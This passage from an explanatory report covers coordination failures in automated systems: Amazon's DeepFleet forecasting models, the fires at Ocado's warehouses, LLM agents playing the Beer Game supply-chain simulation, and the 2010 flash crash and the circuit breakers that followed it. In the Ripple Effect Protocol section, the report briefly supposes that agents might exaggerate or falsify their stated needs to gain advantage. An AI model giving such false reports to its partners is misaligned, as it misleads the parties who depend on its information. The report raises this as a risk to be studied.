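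Position error is the average distance in metres between a robot's predicted and real paths, after aligning the two in time as well as possible, so a robot that takes the predicted route slightly late adds little to the error. Timing error measures how far off the predicted loading and unloading times are. Congestion error is the percentage difference between the predicted and real shares of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way. For example, if trips take 100 minutes but would take 80 if the robots could drive through one another, the real share is 20%, and a model with a 3.4% error would predict about 19.3% or 20.7%.

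| Model | Parameters | Robot-hours of training data | Position error (m) | Timing error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 | 14.91 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.11 | 6.53 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 | 48.29 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 | 21.35 | 14.22% |

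The largest model did worst, although having more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) usually helps. If robots on a floor actually lost 20% of their time because of other robots, the image-floor model's error would correspond to a forecast of about 57%. It also predicted that robots would jump large distances from one second to the next.

The researchers conclude that giving every robot information about the whole floor is an inefficient use of parameters. Local information appears to be enough for most of the forecast, because effects can spread from neighbour to neighbour. But the researchers caution that the models are difficult to compare directly because they were sized to fit the available hardware. The robot-centric model also had about seven times as much training data as the robot-floor model. The robot-floor model still predicted loading and unloading times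 best, so information about the whole floor may help with some predictions.

The data included each robot's goal, which the coordinator had chosen. Deciding where a robot should go is much harder than predicting where it will drive in the next minute, so the results don't suggest that the robots could do without a coordinator.

An error of 8.68 metres is also hard to judge, because the published scores compare the four models only with each other and not with a simple rule, such as assuming that every robot takes the shortest route. Nor do the scores show separately how well the models predict a floor after a breakdown, when a coordinator would need a forecast most. The robot-centric and graph-floor models improved as the researchers enlarged them. The researchers estimate that a few weeks of computing on a small cluster could train a graph-floor model with a billion parameters, almost 80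 times the size of the one they tested.

### What Amazon claims

Amazon's best-known figures about its fleet come from a company announcement on 30 June 2025, not from this test. Amazon said that its one-millionth robot had reached a warehouse in Japan, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). It also claimed that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%.

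The million robots are spread over more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,300 per site. Each floor's fleet has its own coordinator, so a fault in one coordinator need not affect other floors. Floors that rely on the same cloud service could still fail together in an outage like the one at Amazon Web Services in October 2025. *DeepFleet*, which appeared six weeks after the announcement, gives the number of robots only as "hundreds of thousands", possibly because it counts only mobile robots. The announcement doesn't specify what the million includes, or whether Amazon has since retired some of those robots.

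The 10% figure is harder to assess because Amazon's announcement doesn't give the method, the number of sites or the comparison period, and the scientific paper reports no measurements of travel time. In a later article about the research, Amazon described the gain as 10% more efficient "robot deployments", which could mean something different. Amazon also wrote there that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, but at the end of the article it described congestion forecasting as the models' initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal.

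Even if the figure is right, 10% less travel time doesn't mean 10% more orders. If a robot drives for three minutes and then waits two minutes at a workstation, a 10% cut in driving time shortens the whole trip by only 6%.

No independent measurement seems to have appeared since. In October 2026, Infobae still attributed the 10% to the company. It put the fleet at more than a million robots and reported that Amazon expects its number of robotic arms to more than double this year. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that Amazon is also testing a new version of Proteus, a robot that moves freely among people. Workers can instruct the new version in ordinary language, and Amazon plans to use it in Europe from the first half of 2027.

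Independent researchers Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. According to IBTimes UK, they found 40% fewer severe injuries in the robotic warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones, and evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. The comparison can't prove that robots caused the injuries, and the records predate DeepFleet. But the findings are a reason to examine how people at the workstations are affected if the robots do bring shelves sooner.

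### The fires at Ocado's warehouses

A coordinator can reroute robots around a jam but can do little about a fire. Ocado, a British online grocer, stores groceries in dense blocks called grids, and robots drive across the top to pick goods from above. Its warehouse in Andover had more than 500 robots and two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Unlike conventional warehouses, the grids had no aisles and were not designed for people to enter.

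Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs a night-time fire in early February 2019, partly from security camera footage. An electric arc started the fire at 01:41 while a robot was charging. According to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*, the robot's plastic lid caught light. The smoke detection system did not work as designed, and the fire burned for more than half an hour before an engineer saw it at 02:15. Staff then tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly while they were off. Nobody called the fire service until the sprinklers were back on, about an hour after the fire had started.

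By then the fire was deep inside the grid, where nobody could reach it. Crews from seven fire services fought it for four days with hoses, foam and high-pressure lances, but the building was a total loss. Ocado estimated the cost at £100 million, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*.

The fire service's report has no account of how or when anyone stopped the robots. The little evidence there is comes from The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters*, in which some firefighters said that the robots kept moving on the grid while crews fought the fire. If so, either the crews had no reliable way to halt the fleet or nobody used the one they had. Halting the robots would have made the firefighters' work safer, though it wouldn't have put out the fire. The most damaging intervention was by staff, who had control of the sprinklers and made the fire worse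 by overriding them. A safety system that staff can switch off needs a strict rule about who may do it and when.

After the fire, Ocado removed the plastic lids and installed local smoke detectors. Ocado also planned to put heat sensors in the grid, according to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reveals robot battery charger caused Andover warehouse fire*. These changes address two of the main failures at Andover, which were in detecting the fire and limiting its spread.

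Another fire broke out on 16 July 2021 at Ocado's larger warehouse in Erith, south-east London. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gives the cause as a collision between three robots. The company did not explain why they collided. Even when planned routes don't conflict, robots can crash if one strays from its route, for example because of a faulty wheel or a wrong position reading.

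The response at Erith was much better than at Andover. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 staff had left the building before the firefighters arrived. The sprinklers worked, and Ocado reported damage to less than 1% of the grid. Ocado credited measures it had taken after its 2019 safety review. That may well be right, but the Andover fire also started at night while a robot was charging, whereas the brigade was called to Erith at 12:42 in the afternoon. The Erith fire still took more than 13 hours to bring under control because it too was deep-seated.

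The site reopened two days after the fire, at first only to deliver orders. The robots returned to the grid soon afterwards, and the first orders they had picked went out the following week. In the meantime, Ocado's other warehouses took over some of the work, but Erith had handled up to 150,000 orders a week, and CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that Ocado had to cancel thousands.

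## AI agents running a simulated supply chain: the Beer Game

Unlike the robots in a warehouse, the firms in a supply chain have no central coordinator. The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, simplifies the problem of coordinating them to four firms that each make one decision a week. Researchers have recently replaced the students with LLM agents.

### The rules

A factory brews beer for a distributor, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Each player runs one firm and decides every week how many cases to order from its supplier or, at the factory, how many to brew. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much customers buy. Together they try to minimize the chain's total cost.

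The most detailed test with LLM agents is in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *Helicase*. In this version of the game, an order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Each firm pays 0.50 a week for every case it stores and 1.00 a week for every case it owes its customer. The only change during the game is in customer demand, which is four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

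Because of the delay, players typically make the mistake of reordering goods that are already on the way. Suppose the wholesaler is 20 cases short and orders 20. If it looks only at its empty shelves, it orders another 20 the next week and 20 more the week after, so 60 cases arrive to fill a gap of 20. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2003) studied how human players behave in such a chain. According to Long and colleagues' summary, Croson and Donohue's later work traced part of the swings in orders to players who gave too little weight to goods already on the way.

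### Why orders swing more than sales

The bullwhip effect got its name at Procter & Gamble, according to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues. Executives there noticed that families bought Pampers at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) argued in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that orders give suppliers a distorted picture of sales and can mislead them when they plan production. They identified five main causes: forecasting, delivery times, ordering in batches, expected shortages and changing prices. When buyers expect a shortage, for example, they order more than they need to try to get a larger share.

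Forecasting and delivery times are enough to produce the effect, even if every firm acts sensibly. Suppose deliveries take two weeks, so a retailer aims to stock two weeks' worth of average sales, using the average from the past five weeks. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in that target. If customers buy ten cases more than usual one week, the average rises by two cases and the target by four, so the retailer orders 14 more cases than usual.

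Chen and colleagues derived a general formula for this. With a delivery time of L weeks and an average over p weeks, the variance of the orders (their average squared distance from the mean) is at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of sales. For L = 2 and p = 5, the factor is 2.12. The formula assumes that sales vary randomly around a constant level and that firms can return surplus goods for free, although simulations suggested that free returns make little difference. If the retailer also keeps a safety stock and recalculates it every week, the factor can be higher.

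When each of four firms forecasts from the orders it receives, it multiplies their variance by at least 2.12, so the variance of the factory's production is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20, times that of sales. The factors multiply as in the earlier example of the missing motors, but along a line of firms instead of around a loop. The table shows what happens to the Beer Game's one increase in sales, from four cases to eight, if all four firms use the retailer's rule. It counts each firm's weeks from that firm's first changed order.

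| Cases per week | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 6–10 | Weeks 11–15 | Weeks 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Retailer orders | 9.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Wholesaler orders | 11.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Distributor orders | 15.0 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Factory brews | 19.4 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| Factory brews, if all four firms forecast from customer sales | 14.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

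When sales data is shared (last row), the factory no longer comes close to shutting down, and the variance factor falls from about 20 to 9.3. It stays well above one because every firm still adds the change in its own target to the order it passes on. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), an article by the same four researchers, also concludes that sharing demand data reduces the effect but cannot eliminate it.

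In this example, cutting delivery times from two weeks to one would help more than sharing data, because it would reduce the factor for four firms to 4.8. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five would have the same effect, since only the ratio of L to p matters. But a firm that averages over ten weeks takes longer to notice a real change in its customers' habits.

### LLM agents against students

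David Simchi-Levi, who helped derive the formula, also worked on the test with LLM agents. In each game, one language model ran all four firms as four separate agents. Every week, each agent received data on its stock, the cases it owed, the order that had just come in, its own last order and its last delivery. It then chose how many cases to order. The researchers played each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams.

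They also tried helping the agents in two ways. A central program could tell all four the current week's customer demand, and a fixed budget could limit how much each one ordered. The table shows average total costs for a 20-week game. The student teams averaged 3,207.

| Model | No help | Demand shared | Budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | not given |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
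| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The claim that the agents cut costs by up to 80% comes from the lowest figure, 652. Long and colleagues attribute this figure to Qwen-3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters, but their results table lists it under Qwen2.5 3B. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), an earlier article for managers by four of the researchers, reported a saving of up to 67%, which matches the 1,063 for Llama 4 Maverick.

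The agents look better against the student average than against a typical team. The 11 teams in the average had costs ranging from 696 to 8,785, and the researchers excluded a twelfth team whose cost was 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735, and the best agents' costs were 62% lower. GPT-5 mini without help had costs a third below the student average, but seven of the 11 teams did better. The best student team's cost was within 7% of the best agents' average. The use of students as players matters less, since earlier studies found that students and professionals get comparable results in this game.

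The choice of model made the largest difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, which would make them unsuitable for purchasing even if their average costs were low.

Giving the models more data didn't always help. When the central program added a five-week history of demand and an analysis of how it fluctuated, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69%, but the newer models did worse than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock levels and on goods already ordered often made the bullwhip effect stronger, even though the classic mistake of human players is to ignore the goods they have already ordered.

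Small changes to the instructions could matter too. When the researchers changed the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of storage and backlog costs, the Qwen model's cost rose by 70%, from 728 to 1,236. They nevertheless call the effect on newer models negligible. A firm that rewords its agent's instructions would therefore have to test the agent again.

### The same game with a different result

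An average over 30 games also doesn't show how much the games differ. In a longer, 25-week version, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. Qwen-3 4B's cost averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847 in its worst game. The customers, instructions and starting stock were the same every time. The games differed because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question.

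Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences the *agent bullwhip*. They measure it by comparing a firm's orders for a single week, such as week 15, across all 30 games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. Suppose that in three of the games the retailer orders 8, 8 and 9 cases that week, while the factory brews 0, 10 and 40. The retailer's agent is nearly consistent and the factory's is not, even though both run on the same model.

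With Qwen-3 4B, the differences between games were small at the retailer and largest at the distributor and the factory, and they tended to grow over the weeks at each firm. An agent that orders a little more in week 3 has more stock in week 6, so it faces a different decision from the same agent in another game. The agents received feedback on their costs but didn't become steadier with practice.

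Human teams varied even more. In the 25-week game, the six teams the researchers counted had costs between 1,583 and 14,755. But those teams had different people in them, and a firm can find out which of its buyers are good. An LLM agent's good record is less reassuring, because the same agent could have done much worse under the same conditions.

### Separating demand from decisions

In a real firm, orders vary both because customers change their behaviour and because the agent is inconsistent. A standard rule in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the two. If q is the order and D is the course of customer demand, then

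Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)].

The first term measures how much the agent's average order changes with demand. The second measures how much its orders still vary when demand is the same.

For example, demand may be low or high with equal probability. The agent orders 6 or 10 cases when demand is low and 12 or 20 when it is high, again with equal probability. Its average orders are 8 and 16, and the variance between those averages is 16. The variance around each average is 4 when demand is low and 16 when it is high, or 10 on average. The total variance is 26, of which 10 comes from the agent's inconsistency. Long and colleagues call the growth of this inconsistency variance from firm to firm up the chain a *decision bullwhip*.

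All 30 games had the same demand, so the differences between them came from the agents' decisions. To test whether the jump from four cases to eight had caused the trouble by surprising the agents, the researchers ran the game again with customers who bought exactly four cases every week. The agents could have kept the chain stable by ordering four cases each time. Their orders again differed between games, with larger differences further up the chain and later in the game, so the agents had created the swings without any change in demand.

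The researchers also analysed a simplified chain to show how such errors add up. If an agent orders ten cases too many this week, its stock is ten too high next week, so it orders ten too few. One error thus disturbs two orders, and the firms above react to both. Suppose the decisions at each firm have a random error with variance σ², and each firm multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by Γ. The errors then give the orders of firm k, counted from the retailer, a variance of at least

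2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹).

With cautious forecasts, Γ might be 1.21, and the variance of customer demand would roughly double by the time it reached the factory. The agents' own errors would add a variance of nearly 11 times σ² at the factory. Even if Γ were 1, they would add eight times σ². Smoother forecasts, the usual cure for the bullwhip effect, therefore don't eliminate the variance caused by the agents' errors. The calculation assumes that errors are independent across firms and weeks, and that the agents otherwise follow a fixed ordering formula. Both assumptions may be wrong for LLM agents, so the calculation explains the pattern but doesn't predict its size.

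### Why majority votes did not help

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the randomness in the model's orders by having it answer each question 10 times, and in another test 100 times, and placing the most common order. This didn't make the games more alike, and extreme orders remained. Using the median instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy. It overreacts to a backlog or overlooks goods already on the way, and it repeats the same faulty reasoning when asked again. This explains why the orders were poor but doesn't fully explain why they still differed between games, since a model that always made the same mistake would order consistently.

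A close vote could explain the differences. Suppose that after a shortage the model answers "8" 52% of the time and "16" 48% of the time. Even if each vote used 100 answers, 8 would lose about three times in ten. The agent would order 8 cases in some games and 16 in others, and the chain would amplify the difference. Voting works well when a model clearly favours one answer, but it may not do so in the situations where a mistake is expensive.

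### A spending cap and joint training

Two remedies, a *spending cap* and further training on simulated games, did work for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game. The cap is a guardrail that limits an agent's total spending and works with any model. In the table, the relative spread is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average cost. The costs with the cap are calculated from the percentage savings that Long and colleagues report.

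| Set-up | Average cost | Worst game | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The cap cut the average cost by 22% and the worst by 45%. Elsewhere, the researchers report that a budget limit saved the same model only 3%, but that figure matches the 20-week result in a table that names a different model, Qwen2.5 3B. The 22% saving came from a game five weeks longer, which may explain part of the gap because the agents' errors grow over time. The different model or a different limit could also be responsible. A firm therefore could not expect spending caps in general to save 22%.

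The researchers set the cap at twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so if each case counts as one unit of spending, an agent may order 368 cases, an average of almost 15 a week. This cap is loose enough to allow normal orders and stops only the panic buying that follows a shortage.

To set the cap, the researchers had to know the demand for the whole game in advance. If customers had moved to 24 cases a week instead of eight, a retailer that ordered exactly what it sold would have reached the cap in week 19 and then had nothing to sell. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a cap is hard to set when demand is uncertain. In a real firm, the cap would at least mean that a person had to decide whether the agent was ordering too much or customers really wanted more beer before the agent could place more orders.

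The researchers trained the model with *group relative policy optimization*. The model plays a group of games, and the training program compares their results. If four games cost 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,400, the average is 1,100. The program makes the decisions in the two cheaper games more likely and those in the most expensive game less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. Then the model plays again. Demand in the training games was random, so the model couldn't memorise the jump from four to eight.

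In *joint training*, a single model learned from the experience of all four firms. Four copies then ran the firms, each using only its own firm's data. The average cost fell by 40%, and the differences between games almost disappeared. No order reached 100 cases, but some may still have been many times larger than the eight cases customers bought each week. Adding a spending cap to the trained model improved the results only slightly.

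The researchers also trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs. This did worse than no training. Each model had learned to save money for its own firm, but together the models placed erratic orders and raised the total cost. Improving agents one at a time may therefore not improve the group.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Long and colleagues emphasise that joint training uses cost data from the whole chain. But the version that worked best judged each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it, not those of the whole chain. The separate models may therefore have mainly lacked experience of the other three positions, and they may also have had fewer examples to learn from.

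In either case, real firms would find joint training hard to arrange. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewer would all have to share data on their orders and costs and then use the same model, and any flaw in that model would affect all four. A company that owns several stages of its supply chain could do it more easily. For other firms, the spending cap is more realistic, since each can set one on its own.

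### Better agents can make the chain worse

A second experiment supports the warning about improving one agent at a time. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and GPT models play 20-week Beer Games, with 32 games per set-up. Customers bought a random number of cases each week, from zero to eight, and this pattern stayed the same throughout the game. The agents still produced a bullwhip effect and, like human players, gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received.

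The researchers then replaced one of four simpler agents with a stronger reasoning model. At the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, the stronger agent lowered its own firm's costs but raised the chain's total cost. It reasoned more carefully but still relied on the same misleading orders. Replacing a single agent brought a modest improvement only at the retailer, which sees real demand. The total cost was lowest when all four firms had the stronger model and shared data on their stock.

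Sharing stock data made orders steadier for all four models in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, but Long and colleagues found that it often made matters worse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) notes that sharing such data also reduced the bullwhip effect among Croson and Donohue's human players, without eliminating it. The two LLM studies used different models and patterns of demand, which may explain their different results. For now, a firm can't assume that sharing stock data will make its agents' orders steadier.

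Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple formula that adjusts a firm's target stock to recent demand. It produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They counted this against the formula because they wanted to imitate human behaviour, but it would suit a company that wants steady orders. Long and colleagues compared their agents with students, not with a formula of this kind, so their results don't show that a firm needs a language model for this task. LLM agents may be more useful when something happens that a formula ignores, such as a supplier's email about a strike, but the Beer Game contains no such events.

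### The Ripple Effect Protocol

Another approach changes only the messages between the agents. A supplier that receives an order for 120 cases can't tell from it whether the buyer expects to need 120 again next week. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), each agent sends its order with a *sensitivity*, a statement of how the order would change if conditions changed. A retailer might add that it would order 15 more cases if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if the supplier's capacity improved.

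Each round has three main steps in the Beer Game:

1. Every agent receives its neighbours' latest orders and sensitivities.
2. It chooses its own order and writes its own sensitivity.
3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities and uses them to adjust shared planning figures, such as the agent's target stock, for the next round.

No central coordinator is needed, because information passes along the chain from neighbour to neighbour. The sensitivities can be numbers, or ordinary sentences that a language model turns into adjustments.

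Chopra and colleagues tested this protocol in a 20-round game in which customer demand doubled in round 4. In the comparison games, the agents sent each other their orders and an explanation in ordinary language, but no sensitivities. The protocol reduced the total cost by 42%, from $7,300 to $4,251. Orders settled within three or four rounds of the jump in demand, compared with more than ten without the protocol. Written sensitivities worked somewhat better than numerical ones; the total cost with numerical sensitivities was $4,680.

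The idea makes sense, since a supplier that knows a jump is temporary has less reason to build up stock. But the evidence is thin. The researchers ran each set-up only three to five times, with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. If costs varied as much between games as they did for GPT-5 mini, where the relative spread was 45%, an average of five games would have an error of about 20%. The protocol may well help, but the 42% is a rough estimate. The tests also don't show whether the protocol reduces the variation between identical games, which is the problem Long and colleagues identified.

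Chopra and colleagues point out that the protocol depends on honest agents. A retailer that admits how badly it would need extra beer gives its supplier a reason to raise the price. A retailer could also exaggerate its needs to get a larger share in a shortage. The researchers plan to make the protocol work even when some agents send false information, but they haven't tested this yet.

### From the game to a purchasing department

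The Beer Game leaves out much of what makes purchasing difficult. It has one product, fixed costs and one supplier for each firm. Firms cannot bargain, switch suppliers or go bankrupt, and the brewery never breaks down. Agents that bargain on behalf of different owners can fail in other ways, which are easier to see in markets than in this game.

The results could be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Most models in the main comparison were small, and none was a leading model of 2026. Stronger models might order more consistently. Jiang and colleagues found lower costs when all four agents used a stronger model, but the bullwhip effect remained. An agent in a real company could also look up a supplier's delivery dates or ask a colleague before placing an unusual order, which the game doesn't allow.

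As of October 2026, there seems to be no published field trial in which LLM agents placed real orders along a whole supply chain. Long and colleagues nevertheless consider such agents already capable of core supply chain work, and suggest that managers could turn to strategy instead. Their results support a more cautious first step. Before an agent places any real orders, a firm can give it the data from one past week 30 times and compare the answers. If they differ widely, the agent isn't ready. Even if the answers agree, the firm still has to simulate several months with its suppliers included, because in the Beer Game the retailer's orders hardly differed between games while the factory's varied widely.

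## Agents of different owners in one market: the 2010 flash crash and simulated marketplaces

The four agents in the Beer Game shared a goal and couldn't choose their partners. In a market, each agent works for a different owner, and one owner's gain can be another's loss. The best-documented failure of such a group happened in the US financial markets in 2010 and involved fairly simple trading programs.

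### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down by more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated this *flash crash*. Their joint staff report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, traces it to the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders buy and sell it on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago, and one contract was then worth about $50,000.

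That afternoon a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the whole market the minute before, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, within the previous 12 months, had taken the company more than five hours.

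| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The steepest fall in the E-mini begins |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts the E-mini; the program has sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its level before the drop |

At first, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and try to hold little at any time, bought many of the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began selling them to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

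All this trading counted as volume, so the fund's program could sell faster even though there were no more buyers who would keep the contracts. Suppose each contract it sells leads to 12 trades before someone keeps it. Those trades count toward the next minute's volume, and the program sells 9% of that volume, or 1.08 contracts for each one it sold the minute before, so its sales grow by 8% a minute. With five trades per contract, it would sell only 0.45 contracts for each earlier one, and sales would settle down. This is the same kind of loop as the one between the motor buyer and its supplier, but each round took a minute instead of weeks.

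According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds. It guards against chains of *stop orders*, instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. One sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If the chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a percent, the software stops all trades. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

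Once buyers had returned after the pause, the fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts, the larger part of the sale, in about six minutes while the price was rising. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash by itself.

The halt covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and recovered to $39.51 a minute later. Many trading programs had withdrawn, leaving only placeholder offers that nobody had expected to lead to a trade. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. CME Group (2010) called for an end to placeholder offers and for uniform rules on cancelling trades.

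### Who or what caused it

Politicians were quick to blame trading programs, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested a version of this charge using confidential records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They selected the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The relationship between these accounts' holdings and the price did not change significantly while the price was falling.

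The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on a normal day or during the crash, and slower traders of the same type never held more than 1,500. The two groups could therefore absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale. This doesn't fully excuse the high-frequency traders, who sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the halt as the price dropped further, but they were behaving as they always did. A limit on holdings is a sensible guardrail for each firm, and a test of any one firm's program would have found nothing wrong, because the weakness was the low total that all the firms could hold.

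Five years later, US prosecutors accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May it changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. Its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance and agreed to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his help in identifying other market cheats.

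Sarao's admission establishes that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. In another paper with the main title *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the E-mini's waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. They found little or no link between orders as far from the market price as his and later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' account of a large sale in a nervous market consistent with the data. They concede that other programs may have reacted to his orders in ways nobody can now reconstruct.

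Even the role of the halt is disputed. CME Group, which designed the halt, credits it with the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues point to a change in the labelling of trade reports at about the same time. Reports of some share trades had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing outdated prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues do not settle whether the halt, the labels or both brought the buyers back, but in either case traders needed to know which prices they could trust.

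### How stock market circuit breakers trigger

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. The US stock market had a market-wide one in 2010, but prices fell too little in the flash crash to trigger it. The SEC therefore approved a rule for individual shares that June. If a share moved by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it paused on every US exchange. The rule first covered the shares in the S&P 500, and in September the SEC extended it to about twice as many companies and to certain funds.

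Under this rule, trading paused only after a 10% move, which couldn't undo the trades that caused it. The SEC approved its replacement, *limit up–limit down*, in May 2012. The new rule sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks all trades outside it, so Accenture could not have traded at one cent. A share that has averaged $40 and has a 5% band can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, according to the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. Bands are wider for some shares, especially low-priced ones.

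The rule for the whole market also changed, and is now based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that falls of 7% and 13% each stop all trading for 15 minutes, unless they happen after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. Trading stopped four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, each time at the 7% level, according to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*.

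A pause can help because the main problem in a crash is often a lack of willing buyers, and buyers need time to find out what is going on. Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, gave this reason in IFLR's *PRIMER*. During the pause, people can read the news and check whether their programs are working, and the programs can receive fresh prices. When trading resumes, an auction collects everyone's orders and sets one price for all of them, so nobody gains by being a millisecond faster.

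Trading is also easier to pause safely than machinery because nothing physical is left moving. Shares don't spoil or block a corridor while their owners wait to sell them, but a stopped machine may still be unsafe.

But a circuit breaker can frighten people into selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when the session lasted less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. The two limits were so close together that after the first pause, investors had good reason to sell before the second limit locked them in. The length of the pause also matters. An advisory committee to the US regulators thought that the E-mini's five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according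 to FOW.

### What a circuit breaker for parts orders would look like

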